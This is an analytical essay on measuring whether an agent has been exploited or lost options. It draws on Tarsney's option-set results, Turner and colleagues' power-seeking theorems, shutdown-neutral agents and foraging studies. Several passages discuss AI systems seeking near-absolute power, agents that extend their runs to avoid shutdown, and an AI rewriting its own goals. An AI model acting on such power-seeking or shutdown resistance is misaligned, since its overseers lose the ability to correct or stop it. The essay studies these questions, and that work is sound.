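He proves that every agent prefers the larger set in such a case, unless it is indifferent among all the outcomes. The best mixture in the smaller set gives every outcome some probability, so if the agent prefers one outcome to another, the worse one still gets some probability. With the larger set, the agent can move a little of that probability to the better outcome, which raises its expected utility.

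If the robot's utilities for the three places are 1, 0.5 and 0, the best it can do falls from

0.90 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.925

to

0.80 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0 = 0.85.

The expected utility of a second robot, with utilities 1, 0.9 and 0.9 for the three places, falls only from 0.99 to 0.98. In general, the loss is 0.05 times the sum of the gaps in utility between the robot's favourite place and each of the other two. The gaps are 0.5 and 1 for the first robot and 0.1 and 0.1 for the second. The loss is zero only if the robot values all three places equally.

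We should be careful about saying the first robot lost more, because the scale of a utility function is arbitrary. If we stretch the second robot's scale so that its places score 1, 0 and 0, its loss becomes 0.10, more than the first robot's 0.075. To compare the two, we need something both robots could lose. Tarsney notes that an agent will run some risk of a bad outcome to get a larger option set, so we can compare the risks each robot would accept. Suppose being wrecked has a utility of 0 on the original scale for both robots. The first would accept a risk of up to about 8% of being wrecked to get its old sensor back, and the second only about 1%.

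### Losing an option without being worse off

Suppose instead that the robot has perfect navigation, so it can reach any of the three places for certain, and then the road to the warehouse closes. The new option set is again part of the old one, but it touches the old set's edge, because the robot can still reach the depot or the station for certain. Tarsney calls this weaker relation inclusion. If the robot's goal is random and there are no ties, it is worse off only when the warehouse was its favourite place, which has a one-in-three chance.

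Tarsney proves that a random agent is more likely to choose the larger set than a smaller set contained in it. No agent does better with the smaller set, since the larger set contains everything in the smaller one. For any mixture found only in the larger set, some utility function ranks it above everything in the smaller set. Small changes to that utility function don't alter this ranking, so a random agent has some chance of strictly preferring the larger set.

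An agent also closes options whenever it uses them. A robot that drives to its favourite place and stops there has gone from three possible endings to one, but it has got what it wanted. A before-and-after comparison based on inclusion would wrongly report a loss at nearly every decision. A comparison based on interiority avoids this problem because an agent that chooses well keeps the best mixture it had, and unless it is indifferent to everything, that mixture lies on the edge of its old option set. If its choices leave it with only interior options, it has made a mistake.

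An agent can also end up with a strictly smaller option set through bad luck. Suppose the robot with the 0.90 sensor swaps it for a 60% chance of a perfect sensor and a 40% chance of the 0.80 one. This is a good trade, because its chance of reaching its favourite place rises from 0.90 to 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92. If it gets the worse sensor, its new option set is strictly inside the old one, but nobody has exploited it. We therefore have to compare the option sets at the moment of choice, before the outcome of the gamble is known.

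### Relabelling the outcomes

Tarsney thinks that inclusion and interiority can rarely if ever rank the option sets real agents face, because most actions close off some possibilities that other actions leave open. He therefore also considers whether one set would fit inside another if we swapped the names of some outcomes. Under this comparison, an agent that can reach either of two places for certain has more options than an agent that can reach only one, even if that one isn't among the two.

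This makes more sets comparable, but the results are weaker. Suppose the robot can take a single train or go to a junction and choose between two others. All three trains end at the warehouse with probability 1/6. The single train ends at the depot with probability 1/2 and the station with probability 1/3. Those probabilities are 1/3 and 1/2 for the first train at the junction, and 1/6 and 2/3 for the second. If we swap the names of the depot and the station, the single train matches the first train at the junction, so the junction offers more. But a robot that prefers the depot to the station should take the single train, and one that prefers the station should go to the junction. Random robots are equally likely to do either.

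If the smaller set of options, once relabelled, fits strictly inside the larger one, a random agent is more likely to choose the larger set. Tarsney's proof compares the smaller set with its relabelled copy. A random agent is equally likely to prefer either, and it always prefers the larger set to the copy. Agents that prefer the copy to the smaller set therefore prefer the larger set to both. So do some agents that only slightly prefer the smaller set to its copy, which makes the larger set the more likely choice.

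A particular agent can still gain from such a change. Suppose a faulty robot ends up at the depot with a probability of at least 0.60 and at each of the other places with a probability of at least 0.05, and can divide the remaining 0.30 among them all as it likes. After a repair, the minimum is 0.65 for the station and 0.10 for each of the other places, which leaves only 0.15 to divide. If we swap the names of the depot and the station in the new option set, it lies strictly inside the old one. But if the robot wants to reach the station, the repair has raised its best chance from 0.35 to 0.80.

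| How the new option set compares with the old | What a random agent would choose | What a particular agent loses |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the old one (inclusion) | The old set at least as often; more often if anything is missing from the new one | Something or nothing, but it never gains |
| Strictly inside the old one (interiority) | The old set, almost surely | Something, unless it is indifferent to everything |
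| Part of the old one after relabelling | The old set at least as often | It may lose or gain |
| Strictly inside the old one after relabelling | The old set more often | It may lose or gain |

Relabelling can help predict what an unknown agent will choose, but it isn't much use for deciding whether a known agent has suffered a loss.

### What the list of outcomes leaves out

The guarantee from interiority covers only agents that care about the outcomes on the list. A robot that cares only about whether it rains tomorrow, for example, isn't indifferent to everything, but a worse sensor doesn't harm it. If we split each place into a rainy and a dry version, neither sensor lets the robot shift any probability from rain to dry weather. The old option set then has no interior for the new one to lie in, and Tarsney's proof doesn't apply. The finer the list of outcomes, the more likely it is to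 contain differences that the agent can't influence. An observer therefore has to know roughly what the agent cares about, though not which outcomes it prefers, before relying on interiority.

The proof also assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility. Tarsney himself doubts the argument that sufficiently optimized agents must do so because they would otherwise suffer sure losses. A test for exploitation has to work for agents that may not be consistent, so we can't take the assumption for granted.

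Counting every lost option as a loss can go wrong. Losing an option can make the diner with circular preferences easier to satisfy and harder to money-pump. When the shop has all three toppings, the diner always prefers another slice to the one they have. If the shop runs out of onion, the diner can settle on pineapple, which they prefer to mushroom.

We can again rely on a preference outside the circle, here the diner's preference for pizza over no pizza. Suppose the shop used to drop 5% of its orders on the floor, whatever the topping, and now drops 10%. Every option has become worse in the same way, so this is a loss. The higher risk of going hungry takes the place of the missing penny.

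### Averaging over possible goals

Interiority shows that an agent has lost something but not how much. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proposes measuring how well an agent could do from its present position, on average, over many possible goals. The same paper contains the theorem about keeping options open that Thorstad criticizes.

In their model, an agent moves between states and receives a reward at each step that depends on its state. Each step into the future multiplies the weight of a reward by a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. If V is the highest discounted total that the agent can get from state s, and R is the reward for s itself, then

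power of s = average over reward functions of (V − R) × (1 − γ)/γ.

The formula subtracts R because the agent has no control over where it already is. The factor (1 − γ)/γ keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. For an agent stuck in one state forever, V is R/(1 − γ), so the expression after "average" equals R.

Suppose the reward for each state is an independent random number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state has a power of 1/2. If it can pick between two states and stay in the one it picks, it gets the larger of two random numbers, which is 2/3 on average. With three states, the average is 3/4, and with n it is n/(n + 1).

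Closing one of three options therefore reduces the average from 3/4 to 2/3, a fall of 1/12. Two thirds of the agents lose nothing, and the other third, whose favourite state is no longer available, lose 1/4 on average. Closing a second option harms half of the agents, who lose 1/3 on average.

The measure also reflects how well an agent can use its options. Suppose it can stay in state A but can visit state B only on every other step. If it prefers B, its best strategy is to alternate between the two. When it gives the future almost as much weight as the present, its power is about 7/12, between the values for one state and two. When no chance is involved, an older measure called empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in a set number of steps. Turner and colleagues object that the number of steps is arbitrary, and they give an example in which empowerment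 keeps changing depending on whether that number is odd or even.

Turner and colleagues' figures depend on the probabilities we assign to possible rewards. Suppose each state is worth either 0 or 1, independently of the others. If the chance of a 1 is 10%, going from three options to two lowers the average value of the best option from 0.271 to 0.19. If the chance is 90%, the average falls from 0.999 to 0.99. Losing the same option therefore lowers the average nine times as much in the first case. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity. If we were certain that the agent wanted only to be shut down, for example, the shutdown state would have the highest power.

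The average also changes if we describe the same options more finely, a problem closely related to Thorstad's Dreamland. A robot that can go only to the station has a power of 1/2. If we list the station's two platforms separately and draw a random value for each, the same robot scores 2/3. The higher score is reasonable if the robot cares which platform it ends up on, but otherwise we have counted an extra option that makes no difference to it.

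A move that lowers the average can still be the right one for most agents. Turner and colleagues describe an environment where one first move leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. With random rewards, the move to the less powerful state is better two thirds of the time, because going through the more powerful one is usually a detour. Similarly, a hub with trains to all three places doesn't help a robot that is going to the depot and could take a direct road. An observer who treated every fall in the average as a loss would accuse the robot of waste for taking that road.

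### Option sets that nobody can rank without knowing the goal

Tarsney proves that no measure can rank every pair of option sets without assuming a distribution of goals, if a higher rank has to mean that a random agent is more likely to choose that set however we draw its goals.

His proof compares two option sets for an agent facing any number of outcomes. With three outcomes, we can think of them as two navigation systems:

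- The avoider lets the robot rule out one place. The robot then ends up at each of the other two with probability 1/2.
- The seeker lets the robot favour one place, which it reaches with probability 3/5. It ends up at each of the other two with probability 1/5.

A robot that is easy to please, with utilities 1, 1 and 0, gets 1 from the avoider and 4/5 from the seeker. One that is hard to please, with utilities 1, 0 and 0, gets 1/2 from the avoider and 3/5 from the seeker. Random agents will therefore mostly choose the avoider if nearly all of them are easy to please, and the seeker if nearly all are hard to please. We can't infer which kind is more common from our ignorance of which outcomes an agent prefers.

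Suppose the robot's best place has utility 1, its second choice has utility u, and its worst place has utility 0. The avoider then gives it (1 + u)/2 and the seeker gives it 3/5 + u/5, which are equal when u = 1/3. So a robot that swaps its avoider for a seeker loses if u is more than 1/3 and gains if u is less.

An average always produces a ranking, but the ranking may be wrong for the agent in question. With independent rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, the avoider scores 0.625 and the seeker 0.60. Tarsney considers another natural measure, which takes the highest probability the agent can give to each possible group of outcomes and averages the results. The avoider again scores higher, at about 0.69 to the seeker's 0.65. Both measures would misjudge the loss to a hard-to-please robot that gave up its seeker.

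Rankings become more informative when one of the option sets is close to what Tarsney calls absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. Absolute power includes every other option set. A robot that trades perfect navigation for the seeker is worse off unless it is indifferent to all three places. If it trades perfect navigation for the avoider, it is worse off unless it has two equal favourites or is indifferent to all three. Expected utility changes gradually as the option set changes, so near-absolute power is almost as valuable as absolute power. Tarsney expects this to matter for AI systems with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. It would be less informative about systems in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful agents have many rivals, and seeking power usually carries risks and rules out other things they might want.

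An agent can have absolute power over something small. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they would all agree to whatever any of them suggested. Each of them has absolute power over the toppings. If one of them has to accept a topping drawn at random, that person is worse off unless they like all the toppings equally. The others keep all their power, so one agent's lost options needn't be another's gain. For a program with full control over a narrow task, a sharp fall in its options may be good evidence of a loss, as long as the program doesn't care about much outside that task.

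### Options an agent can't find, or has to pay to consider

Turner and colleagues point out that you are free to buy the ticket that will win next week's lottery. They use this example to show that their measure can overstate what an agent is able to do. They describe an environment in which half of the first moves lead left and half lead right. On the left, half of the next moves lead to one final state and half to another. On the right, the number of next moves is ten billion digits long. One leads to a first final state, one to a second, and all the others to a third.

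The formal measure favours going right, which leads to three final states instead of two. An agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find two of those three, so it does better on the left. Turner and colleagues therefore suggest averaging what the agent would achieve with the best plan it knows. With evenly spread rewards, an agent that moves at random scores 1/2. It scores 3/4 once it has learned to reach the three easy states, and would score 5/6 if it knew how to reach all five. Blocking the moves to the two hard-to-find states lowers the formal measure, but the agent loses nothing it was likely to use.

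A sequel, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), extends the results about keeping options open to agents that don't choose optimally. On the website TurnTrout, Alexander Turner calls the earlier focus on optimal policies misleading and lists the kinds of agent that the sequel covers. One kind samples a few plans at random and picks the best. Such an agent tends to end up wherever there are more plans to sample. But suppose it always compares two plans, and each plan leads to a different outcome whose value is independent and evenly distributed between 0 and 1. The outcome it picks is then worth 2/3 on average, whether it samples from three plans or a hundred. An agent's tendency to keep its options open is therefore not evidence that it would be worse off with fewer.

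We can also quantify Gallow's point that a longer menu takes longer to think about. Suppose that examining each option reduces an agent's payoff by 0.02, on the same scale as its rewards, and that it must examine every option before choosing. With n options, it gets n/(n + 1) − 0.02n on average. That comes to 0.69 for three options, 0.74 for six and 0.55 for twenty, so deleting fourteen of the twenty at random beforehand would leave the agent better off on average. The fourth option adds 0.05 to the expected best reward, while the twentieth adds about 0.002, far less than the 0.02 deduction for examining it.

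If the agent can stop reading after six options, the long menu doesn't harm it. It can also be worth paying someone to shorten the list, so an observer who sees an agent spend compute to get fewer options shouldn't assume that it has wasted anything. Tarsney's results can in principle cover this case if we include the time and compute used for thinking in the outcomes. "The best of six, found quickly" is then an outcome that the longer menu may not offer. But the observer would have to know how much time and compute the agent uses for thinking, and Tarsney's model leaves these out.

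### Agents that gain by binding themselves

An agent may also close options to change what others do. Suppose an agent has 10 GPU-hours of prepaid credit and wants a battery worth 8 GPU-hours to it. The seller would accept anything above 2. If both sides know this, they might settle on 5. Instead, the agent first commits 7 of its hours to jobs it was going to run anyway and can no longer cancel. It shows the seller that it has only 3 hours left, and the seller accepts those 3 hours for the battery.

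The agent can no longer offer 4 GPU-hours or more, but it has saved 2. It has lost options if we count the prices it can offer, but it has kept the best available outcome. The agent could commit its hours from the start, so its original option set already included making that commitment and then buying the battery for 3. Self-binding is therefore no exception to Tarsney's results, but it makes the option set much harder to observe, because we have to know how the seller would respond to each move.

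The plan also depends on the seller seeing and believing the commitment. Otherwise, the seller may hold out for 5. There is then no sale, and the agent misses a battery it could have bought for 3 GPU-hours less than it was worth.

An AI system might be able to bind itself more thoroughly than this. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* lists credible commitment and self-modification among the abilities that machine intelligence may change. Miller and Yampolskiy, in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, argue that a general AI system might have reason to change its own goals so that it can bargain, make promises or resist blackmail. Others would need to see those goals, at least in part, for the same reason the seller had to see the committed hours.

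Suppose a blackmailer threatens to delete an agent's files unless it pays. If the agent visibly changes itself so that it would never pay to protect files, the threat becomes pointless. The agent has given up the option of paying, but it is better off if the blackmailer goes away. If the blackmailer deletes the files anyway, the agent may no longer mind, because its goals have changed. It seems best to judge the change by the goals the agent had beforehand and the risk it could foresee. By that standard, accepting a small chance of losing the files in return for far fewer threats may have been a good trade, even if the files are later deleted.

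## Agents for which the resources are worth little, or worth different amounts at different times

Suppose a program has one job to do, which takes 10 GPU-hours. It holds 100 GPU-hours of prepaid credit and loses one each time it completes a cycle of trades. Every loss is the same size when measured in GPU-hours. But the first 90 cycles leave the program no worse off by its own goal, because it can still do the job. The 91st leaves it with 9 GPU-hours, which is too few.

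The first 90 rounds are false alarms, because the resource count shows a loss but the agent is no worse off by its own goal. The opposite error is a missed loss, where the agent is worse off but the count doesn't show it. Both errors happen because the count leaves out marginal worth, which is how much one more unit of a resource helps the agent achieve its goal at a given moment. For this program, the marginal worth of a GPU-hour is zero until only 10 are left.

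If a half-finished job is useless, the marginal worth of a GPU-hour drops back to zero after the 91st round. The nine GPU-hours left can't finish the job, so losing them in rounds 92 to 100 does no further harm. The count includes 100 equal losses, but only the 91st made a difference.

The program would have finished if it had skipped any one of the 91 rounds, so the 91st may not deserve all the blame. The first 90 were harmless only if the trading stopped there. After five rounds, an observer can't yet say that the program has lost anything, but a program that will accept the same trades for as long as someone offers them is heading for a loss.

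### Whether spare resources still have a use

One reply is that no agent can be certain of success, so it can always use spare resources to make success more likely. An example is Bostrom's agent that keeps checking whether it has made 32 paperclips. Suppose the program's finished job has a 10% chance of containing an error, and each check takes 10 GPU-hours and halves that chance. With 90 spare GPU-hours, the program can run nine checks, which reduce the chance of an error to about 0.02%. If it loses 10 of those hours, it can run only eight checks, and the chance is about 0.04%.

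So the lost GPU-hours did harm the program, but only slightly. Losing the last 10 spare GPU-hours would raise the chance of an error from 5% to 10%, an increase 256 times as large as the one from the earlier loss. Because success is uncertain, there is reason to count both as losses, but they are still equal when measured in GPU-hours.

The reply also fails in some cases. If the checking software can't recognize a certain kind of error, running it nine times won't catch that error. The program's operator may end the session when the program hands in its work, leaving no time for checks. Or the program's goal may only require the job to be at least 99% likely to be correct. Four checks are enough for that, so the program needs 50 GPU-hours in all and has no use for the other 50.

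An observer often cannot rule these cases out. The more an agent's stock of a resource exceeds what it could plausibly use, the weaker a small loss is as evidence of exploitation.

### Goals about the route, and goals that favour using things up

An observer who counts resources also assumes that the agent doesn't care how it reached its current state. This is false in the extreme case of an agent that likes going in circles, but it can also be false for agents with more ordinary goals. Suppose a delivery robot wants to avoid driving past a school while the children are leaving, and takes a detour that uses an extra kilowatt-hour. An observer who looks only at parcels and battery charge will conclude that the robot wasted that energy.

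The same goal can also cause a count of resources to miss a loss. If the robot takes a wrong turn and drives past the school, it saves the kilowatt-hour and delivers the parcel on time. The count shows a saving, although the robot has failed at something it cares about. Bob, who wanted to get out of debt but also to act with honour, would be in the same position if he paid his debts by cheating a friend.

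Any behaviour maximizes some goal about the whole route, so we shouldn't invent such a goal after seeing what an agent did. We can still consider a goal we already know about. A wish to avoid the school rules out particular routes at particular times, so we can tell when the robot has gone against it.

Some agents want to use a resource up. Suppose a technician tells a robot to run its battery down to 30% before it ships abroad. The robot can do this by driving in circles, and every kilowatt-hour it loses brings it closer to its goal. If a colleague plugs it in overnight, an energy count would record a gain, even though the robot has to drain its battery again.

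An agent that wants to get rid of a resource can still need some of it to do so. For example, an agent that wants to empty an abandoned fuel depot needs fuel for the truck that hauls the fuel away. Losing a litre from the depot helps the agent, but losing a litre from the truck's tank may leave it stranded. An observer who tracks only the total amount of fuel could see the same one-litre loss in both cases.

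### Agents that don't care how long they run

Time is a particularly poor unit for the kind of agent that Thornley (2025) proposes in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*. These agents are meant not to resist shutdown. They have preferences between runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths, where a run is everything that happens to an agent until it is shut down.

On Thornley's definition, an agent prefers one option to another if it would always choose the first, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. A paperclip-making agent of the kind he describes would always choose a five-hour run with 10 paperclips over a five-hour run with 9. But it would choose at random between a two-hour run with 3 paperclips and a five-hour run with 9, 10 or even a million.

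He argues that an agent like this won't give up anything to make a longer run more likely. He proves that, under some further conditions, it maximizes expected utility while ignoring how likely each run length is. It acts roughly as you might if you were certain you couldn't change your chance of dying at any moment.

If an agent doesn't care how long its run lasts, a trade that cuts the run from five hours to two and brings nothing in return leaves it no worse off by its own preferences, even though it has lost three hours. But the agent can still be worse off if it wastes time during a run. If it spends an hour of a five-hour run going in circles, and makes 8 paperclips instead of 10, it has done worse than it could have in a run of the same length. An observer should therefore count the hours the agent wastes during a run but not the hours by which the run is shortened.

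Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, shows how much an agent like this may pass up, using simple grid games in which Cullen and colleagues trained agents to be neutral about how long a run lasts. In his example, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. Ordinarily trained agents often press the button to get time to collect more coins. A fully neutral agent ends up with the short run half the time.

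Suppose the most an agent can collect is 1 coin in two steps and 100 coins in five. An ordinary agent that always presses the button gets 100 coins, while the neutral agent averages 50.5. Cullen and colleagues measure usefulness by dividing the coins an agent collects by the most it could have collected in a run of the same length, so both agents get a perfect score. Thorstad compares this to the bad argument that you shouldn't pay taxes because, whether or not you go to jail, you will be better off having kept the money. That argument ignores the fact that not paying makes you more likely to go to jail. He notes that Cullen and colleagues know their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

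The missing coins matter to anyone who wanted them, but they don't show that the agent was exploited, because it had no preference for the longer run.

Measuring only the change in running time can also overlook a real loss. Suppose the paperclip agent starts with the prospect of a five-hour run with 10 paperclips. It swaps this for a two-hour run with 3, then swaps that for a five-hour run with 9. Since it has no preference against either swap, it may accept both by chance. It ends with the same running time and one paperclip fewer, which is worse by its own preferences.

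The swaps resemble those between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, and the agent can again protect itself by refusing any option worse than one it has already turned down. Some philosophers think it is irrational for past choices to affect present ones in this way. Thornley replies that this objection matters little to someone building an agent, who only needs to know whether such an agent is possible.

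### Losing the one thing the agent wants

Agents with more ordinary preferences can also lose something that the count leaves out. Suppose an agent wants as many paperclips as possible, and holds 50 GPU-hours and 20 paperclips. It moves its credit from one computing provider to a second, then to a third, then back to the first, and loses a paperclip on the last move, much as the pizza diner loses a penny. It now has 19 paperclips, but a compute count shows no loss because the agent still has 50 GPU-hours.

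An observer could add paperclips to the list of resources, but would only think to do so if they already knew something about this agent's goal. GPU-hours are on the list because nearly any agent can use them, while very few agents would mind losing a paperclip.

A count of the agent's resources can show a gain when the agent has lost. Suppose the agent sells 10 paperclips for 3 GPU-hours, and can make 2 paperclips with each GPU-hour. It has more compute but will end up with 4 fewer paperclips. If it could make 5 paperclips with each GPU-hour, the same sale would leave it with 5 more.

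Judging an agent only by its remaining compute is most misleading at the end of its run, when there is no time left to turn compute into anything else. An agent that finishes with no GPU-hours and 120 paperclips has done far better than one that finishes with 50 GPU-hours and 20 paperclips, but comparing only their remaining compute would rank the second agent higher.

### Resources that belong to a rival

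An agent may be worse off because another agent has more. Suppose two programs are about to bid for the same cluster of chips, and the one with more credit will win. The first has 10 GPU-hours of credit and the second has 9. The first then accepts a deal that gives it 1 more GPU-hour and gives the second 3 more. The first now has 11, but the second has 12 and wins the cluster.

Counting GPU-hours can also make a program look exploited when it wasn't. If the rival starts with 12 GPU-hours, our program might give up 3 of its 10 to make the rival lose 6. Our program loses 3 GPU-hours, but it now has 7 to the rival's 6 and will win.

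We can't fix this by always subtracting what other agents hold. If two delivery robots work from the same depot and both want every parcel delivered, one can give the other 2 kilowatt-hours without losing anything, as long as the parcels still arrive. We could write an agent's position as

own holding + w × the other agent's holding,

where w is near 1 for a partner that wants the same thing and can use the resource equally well, 0 for a stranger whose holdings make no difference, and negative for a rival. But to choose w, the observer has to know something about what both agents want.

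### Electricity by night and by day

An agent may always want a resource but value it more at some times than at others. Suppose a kilowatt-hour is worth 1 to an agent at night and 3 by day, measured by how much it advances the agent's goal. The agent gives up 2 kilowatt-hours at night and gets 1 back the next day. It has lost 1 kilowatt-hour, but it gave up a value of 2 × 1 = 2 and received 1 × 3 = 3, so it gained 1 in terms of its goal.

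If the agent makes the reverse trade, giving up 1 kilowatt-hour by day for 2 at night, the count shows a gain of 1. Measured by its goal, the agent gave up energy worth 3 and received energy worth 2, so it lost 1. If it swapped 1 kilowatt-hour by day for 1 at night every day, the count would stay at zero while the agent lost 2 each time.

These verdicts assume that the agent can't store electricity. With a perfect battery that had room to spare, it could save the 2 night-time kilowatt-hours for the day, when they would be worth 6, so swapping them for 1 daytime kilowatt-hour, worth 3, would be a bad trade. If the battery returns only a fraction e of what goes in, a kilowatt-hour at night is worth 1 or 3e, whichever is larger. Giving 2 for 1 is then a gain only if 6e is less than 3, so the battery must lose more than half of what it stores. Most batteries lose much less, so the trade makes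 sense mainly for an agent that has no battery or whose battery is full.

### What animals choose when they are hungry

Biologists have met this problem when studying how animals choose food. Food is worth more to a hungry animal than to a full one, but biologists often treat an animal as simply trying to gain energy as quickly as possible, because energy is easier to measure than the number of offspring the animal will leave. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* (Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik, 2004) gives the example of a diner who prefers lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee straight afterwards, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later. Nobody would call the diner irrational, even though these preferences form a circle.

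One experiment tested whether hunger could explain some apparently irrational choices in starlings. The birds pecked coloured keys, each of which gave a fixed amount of food after a fixed delay, followed by a 60-second gap. Two keys were the main options, and the other two were decoys with a worse ratio of food to delay.

| Key | Units of food | Delay | Food per second of delay | Food per minute, with the gap |
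|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large option | 5 | 10 s | 0.5 | 4.3 |
| Quick option | 2 | 4 s | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Large decoy | 5 | 20 s | 0.25 | 3.8 |
| Quick decoy | 1 | 4 s | 0.25 | 0.9 |

A consistent chooser's preference between the two main options shouldn't depend on which decoy is present. Earlier researchers found that decoys changed animals' choices and took this as a sign of irrationality. But a bird that trains with the large decoy also eats more than one that trains with the quick decoy, so the two birds aren't equally hungry when they choose.

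Schuck-Paim and colleagues first tested ten starlings without the decoys, giving them free food to match what each decoy would have provided. The birds preferred the large option more strongly when they had eaten less (p < 0.008). The researchers then trained twelve other starlings with the decoys. For six of them, they added food so that total intake was the same with either decoy, and they found no difference in preference (p = 0.68). The other six got no added food, and again tended to prefer the large option more when the decoy had provided less food (p = 0.06).

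The comparison with decoys is weak evidence because each group had only six birds. The p-value of 0.06 just misses the usual standard of 0.05, and a real effect of the decoys could easily go undetected in groups that small. The experiment with free food is more convincing because it produced the change in preference without decoys.

Their explanation is that the large option is always better, but a well-fed bird loses less by choosing the quick one. The difference is 3 units of food whether the bird is hungry or well fed. If the benefit of food grows with the logarithm of a bird's reserves, those 3 units are worth about three times as much to a bird with 10 units in reserve as to one with 40. The well-fed starlings were also slower to start pecking.

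Schuck-Paim and colleagues suggest that hunger may also explain an earlier study of grey jays, which store food for later. Some of the jays had collected about 62 raisins during training and others about 25. Each jay then chose between one raisin a short way into a tube and three raisins further in, which probably seemed more dangerous to reach. The jays with smaller stores were keener on the three raisins. The original study attributed this to a bias in how the birds compared options, but the jays with smaller stores may just have needed the food more. Schuck-Paim and colleagues don't claim that hunger explains every inconsistency in animals' choices, and they warn that its effect can go in either direction.

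### Choices that depend on what comes next

Hunger can make an animal choose less food on average. Suppose a small bird at dusk has time to visit one more feeder. One feeder always gives 3 units of food. The other gives 8 units a quarter of the time and otherwise nothing, for an average of 2. If the bird needs 2 more units to survive the night, it should choose the first feeder. If it needs 6, it should choose the second, because 3 units won't save it. That choice gives up 1 unit of food on average but raises the bird's chance of survival from zero to 25%.

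The biologists Houston, McNamara and Steer argued in 2007 that natural selection can favour choices that look inconsistent, because the best choice depends on an animal's reserves and what it can expect later. BioEd Online's *why irrational choices can be rational* describes a later model by Trimmer and colleagues, in which foods may appear or vanish while the animal is eating something else. For some food values and probabilities of these events, the animal does best by choosing food A over B, B over C, and C over A.

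We can see how this happens by giving a program pairs of jobs to choose from:

- Job A takes 3 minutes and has to start at once.
- Job B takes 1 minute and has to start within 4 minutes.
- Job C takes 5 minutes, has to start within 2 minutes, and is worth more than A.

Given A and B, the program starts with A, because B can wait until A is done. Given B and C, it starts with B, because it can finish B before C has to start. Given C and A, it has time for only one, so it does C. It has picked A over B, B over C and C over A, but in each case it has achieved as much as it could.

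Nobody can use these choices to exploit the program. When it picked A over B, it was choosing "A and then B" over "B alone". If a seller offered it swaps that always left it with a single job, it would rank the jobs by value and stop at the best one. To show that an agent's preferences are circular, an observer therefore has to make sure that the agent loses any option it turns down.

### Cheap mistakes and real ones

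Animals make inconsistent choices, and they may make more of them when little is at stake. *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates* reports the choices a monkey called Ada made between pairs of foods. When she was full, her preferences among several sets of three foods were circular, so that she preferred the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Ada chose only twice between each pair, so some of these circles may be due to chance. But if food is worth very little to a full monkey, she also has little to lose by choosing carelessly. A program with 90 spare GPU-hours might be careless with them for the same reason, and we could infer little from this about how it trades when compute is scarce.

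In other experiments the loss seems real. Pompilio and Kacelnik, in *State-dependent learning and suboptimal choice*, describe starlings that learned about two sources of identical food, one when they were hungrier than the other. The birds later preferred the source they had used when hungrier, whether or not they were hungry during the test. This preference can lead starlings to choose a source with a longer delay than the alternative. Their present hunger doesn't justify the extra wait. They seem to be using a value they learned under different conditions.

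An artificial agent could make the same mistake. *Coherence of Caches and Agents* points out that an agent which stores estimates of how useful things are will choose badly wherever those estimates are wrong. A program that learned during a shortage to give up a lot for a GPU-hour might keep doing so after the shortage ended. An observer who assumed the program currently needed the compute would miss the loss.

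Starlings will also accept less food in return for information they can't use. *Irrational choice and the value of information* (Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik, 2015) describes an experiment in which starlings chose between options that delivered food with different probabilities after a delay. When one option signalled straight after the choice whether food was coming, the birds strongly preferred it, even though it was less likely to deliver any. The preference disappeared when the signal came just before the food was due.

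Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that the birds' preference for knowing the outcome early would bring in more food in the wild, where a predator that knows its prey has escaped can give up the chase. In the experiment, the birds got less food because of it. We could still excuse them by supposing that they like to know early for its own sake. Whether we accept that excuse depends on whether we judge the birds by what they seem to want or by how much they eat.

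### Weighting each change by what it is worth

The obvious repair is to multiply each change in a resource by its marginal worth at that moment. Let V(r, t) be the most that an agent can expect to achieve, by its own goal, if it holds resources r at time t. The marginal worth of resource i is then the rate at which V rises with the amount of i:

λᵢ(t) = ∂V/∂rᵢ.

Economists call a weight like this a shadow price. If Δrᵢ(t) is the change in resource i at time t, the agent's loss from a series of small changes is

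loss = −Σ λᵢ(t) × Δrᵢ(t),

where the sum runs over all the resources and times. For the agent that gives 2 kilowatt-hours at night for 1 by day, this gives −(1 × (−2) + 3 × 1) = −1, which is a gain of 1.

The same formula covers most of the other cases. Spare GPU-hours have a weight of zero, and paperclips have a positive weight for an agent that wants them. A rival's credit has a negative weight, and so does battery charge for the robot that is trying to run its battery down. For large changes, we need to compare V before and after the change instead of using the weights. If the program with 100 GPU-hours lost 91 of them at once, the formula would show no loss because GPU-hours had a weight of zero at the start, but the program could no longer do its job.

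But the value V of a position depends on the agent's goal. *Coherence of Caches and Agents* describes a game in which a player starts with a whole number from 0 to 99 and has ten turns to change it, for example by adding 2 or subtracting 1. The score depends only on the final number. If the score is the final number itself, holding 97 with one turn left is worth 99, because the player can add 2. If the score is 99 minus the final number, the same position is worth 3, because the best the player can do is subtract 1. We have to work backwards from the goal to find what any earlier position is worth.

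So the repair is circular. We wanted to count resources because we didn't know the agent's goal, but we can't decide how to count them without knowing it. If we did know the goal, we could compare V before and after the trades directly and wouldn't need to count resources.

We inferred the rate between GPU-hours and kilowatt-hours from the agent's own trades, but we can't reliably infer the weights that way if they can be different every night and every day. We could then find weights that justify almost any trade in which the agent gets something back, so an agent that wastes electricity at random would look like one whose needs keep changing.

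The inference is informative only if we limit how the weights can change. Suppose every night is alike and every day is alike. If the agent gives 2 kilowatt-hours at night for 1 by day on Monday, and gives 1 by day for 1 at night on Tuesday, then no positive weights fit both trades. The first requires a kilowatt-hour to be worth at least twice as much by day as at night, and the second requires it to be worth no more by day than at night. But this conclusion depends on the assumption that the days are alike, and a heatwave on Monday could explain both trades.

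### How much of the goal an observer needs to know

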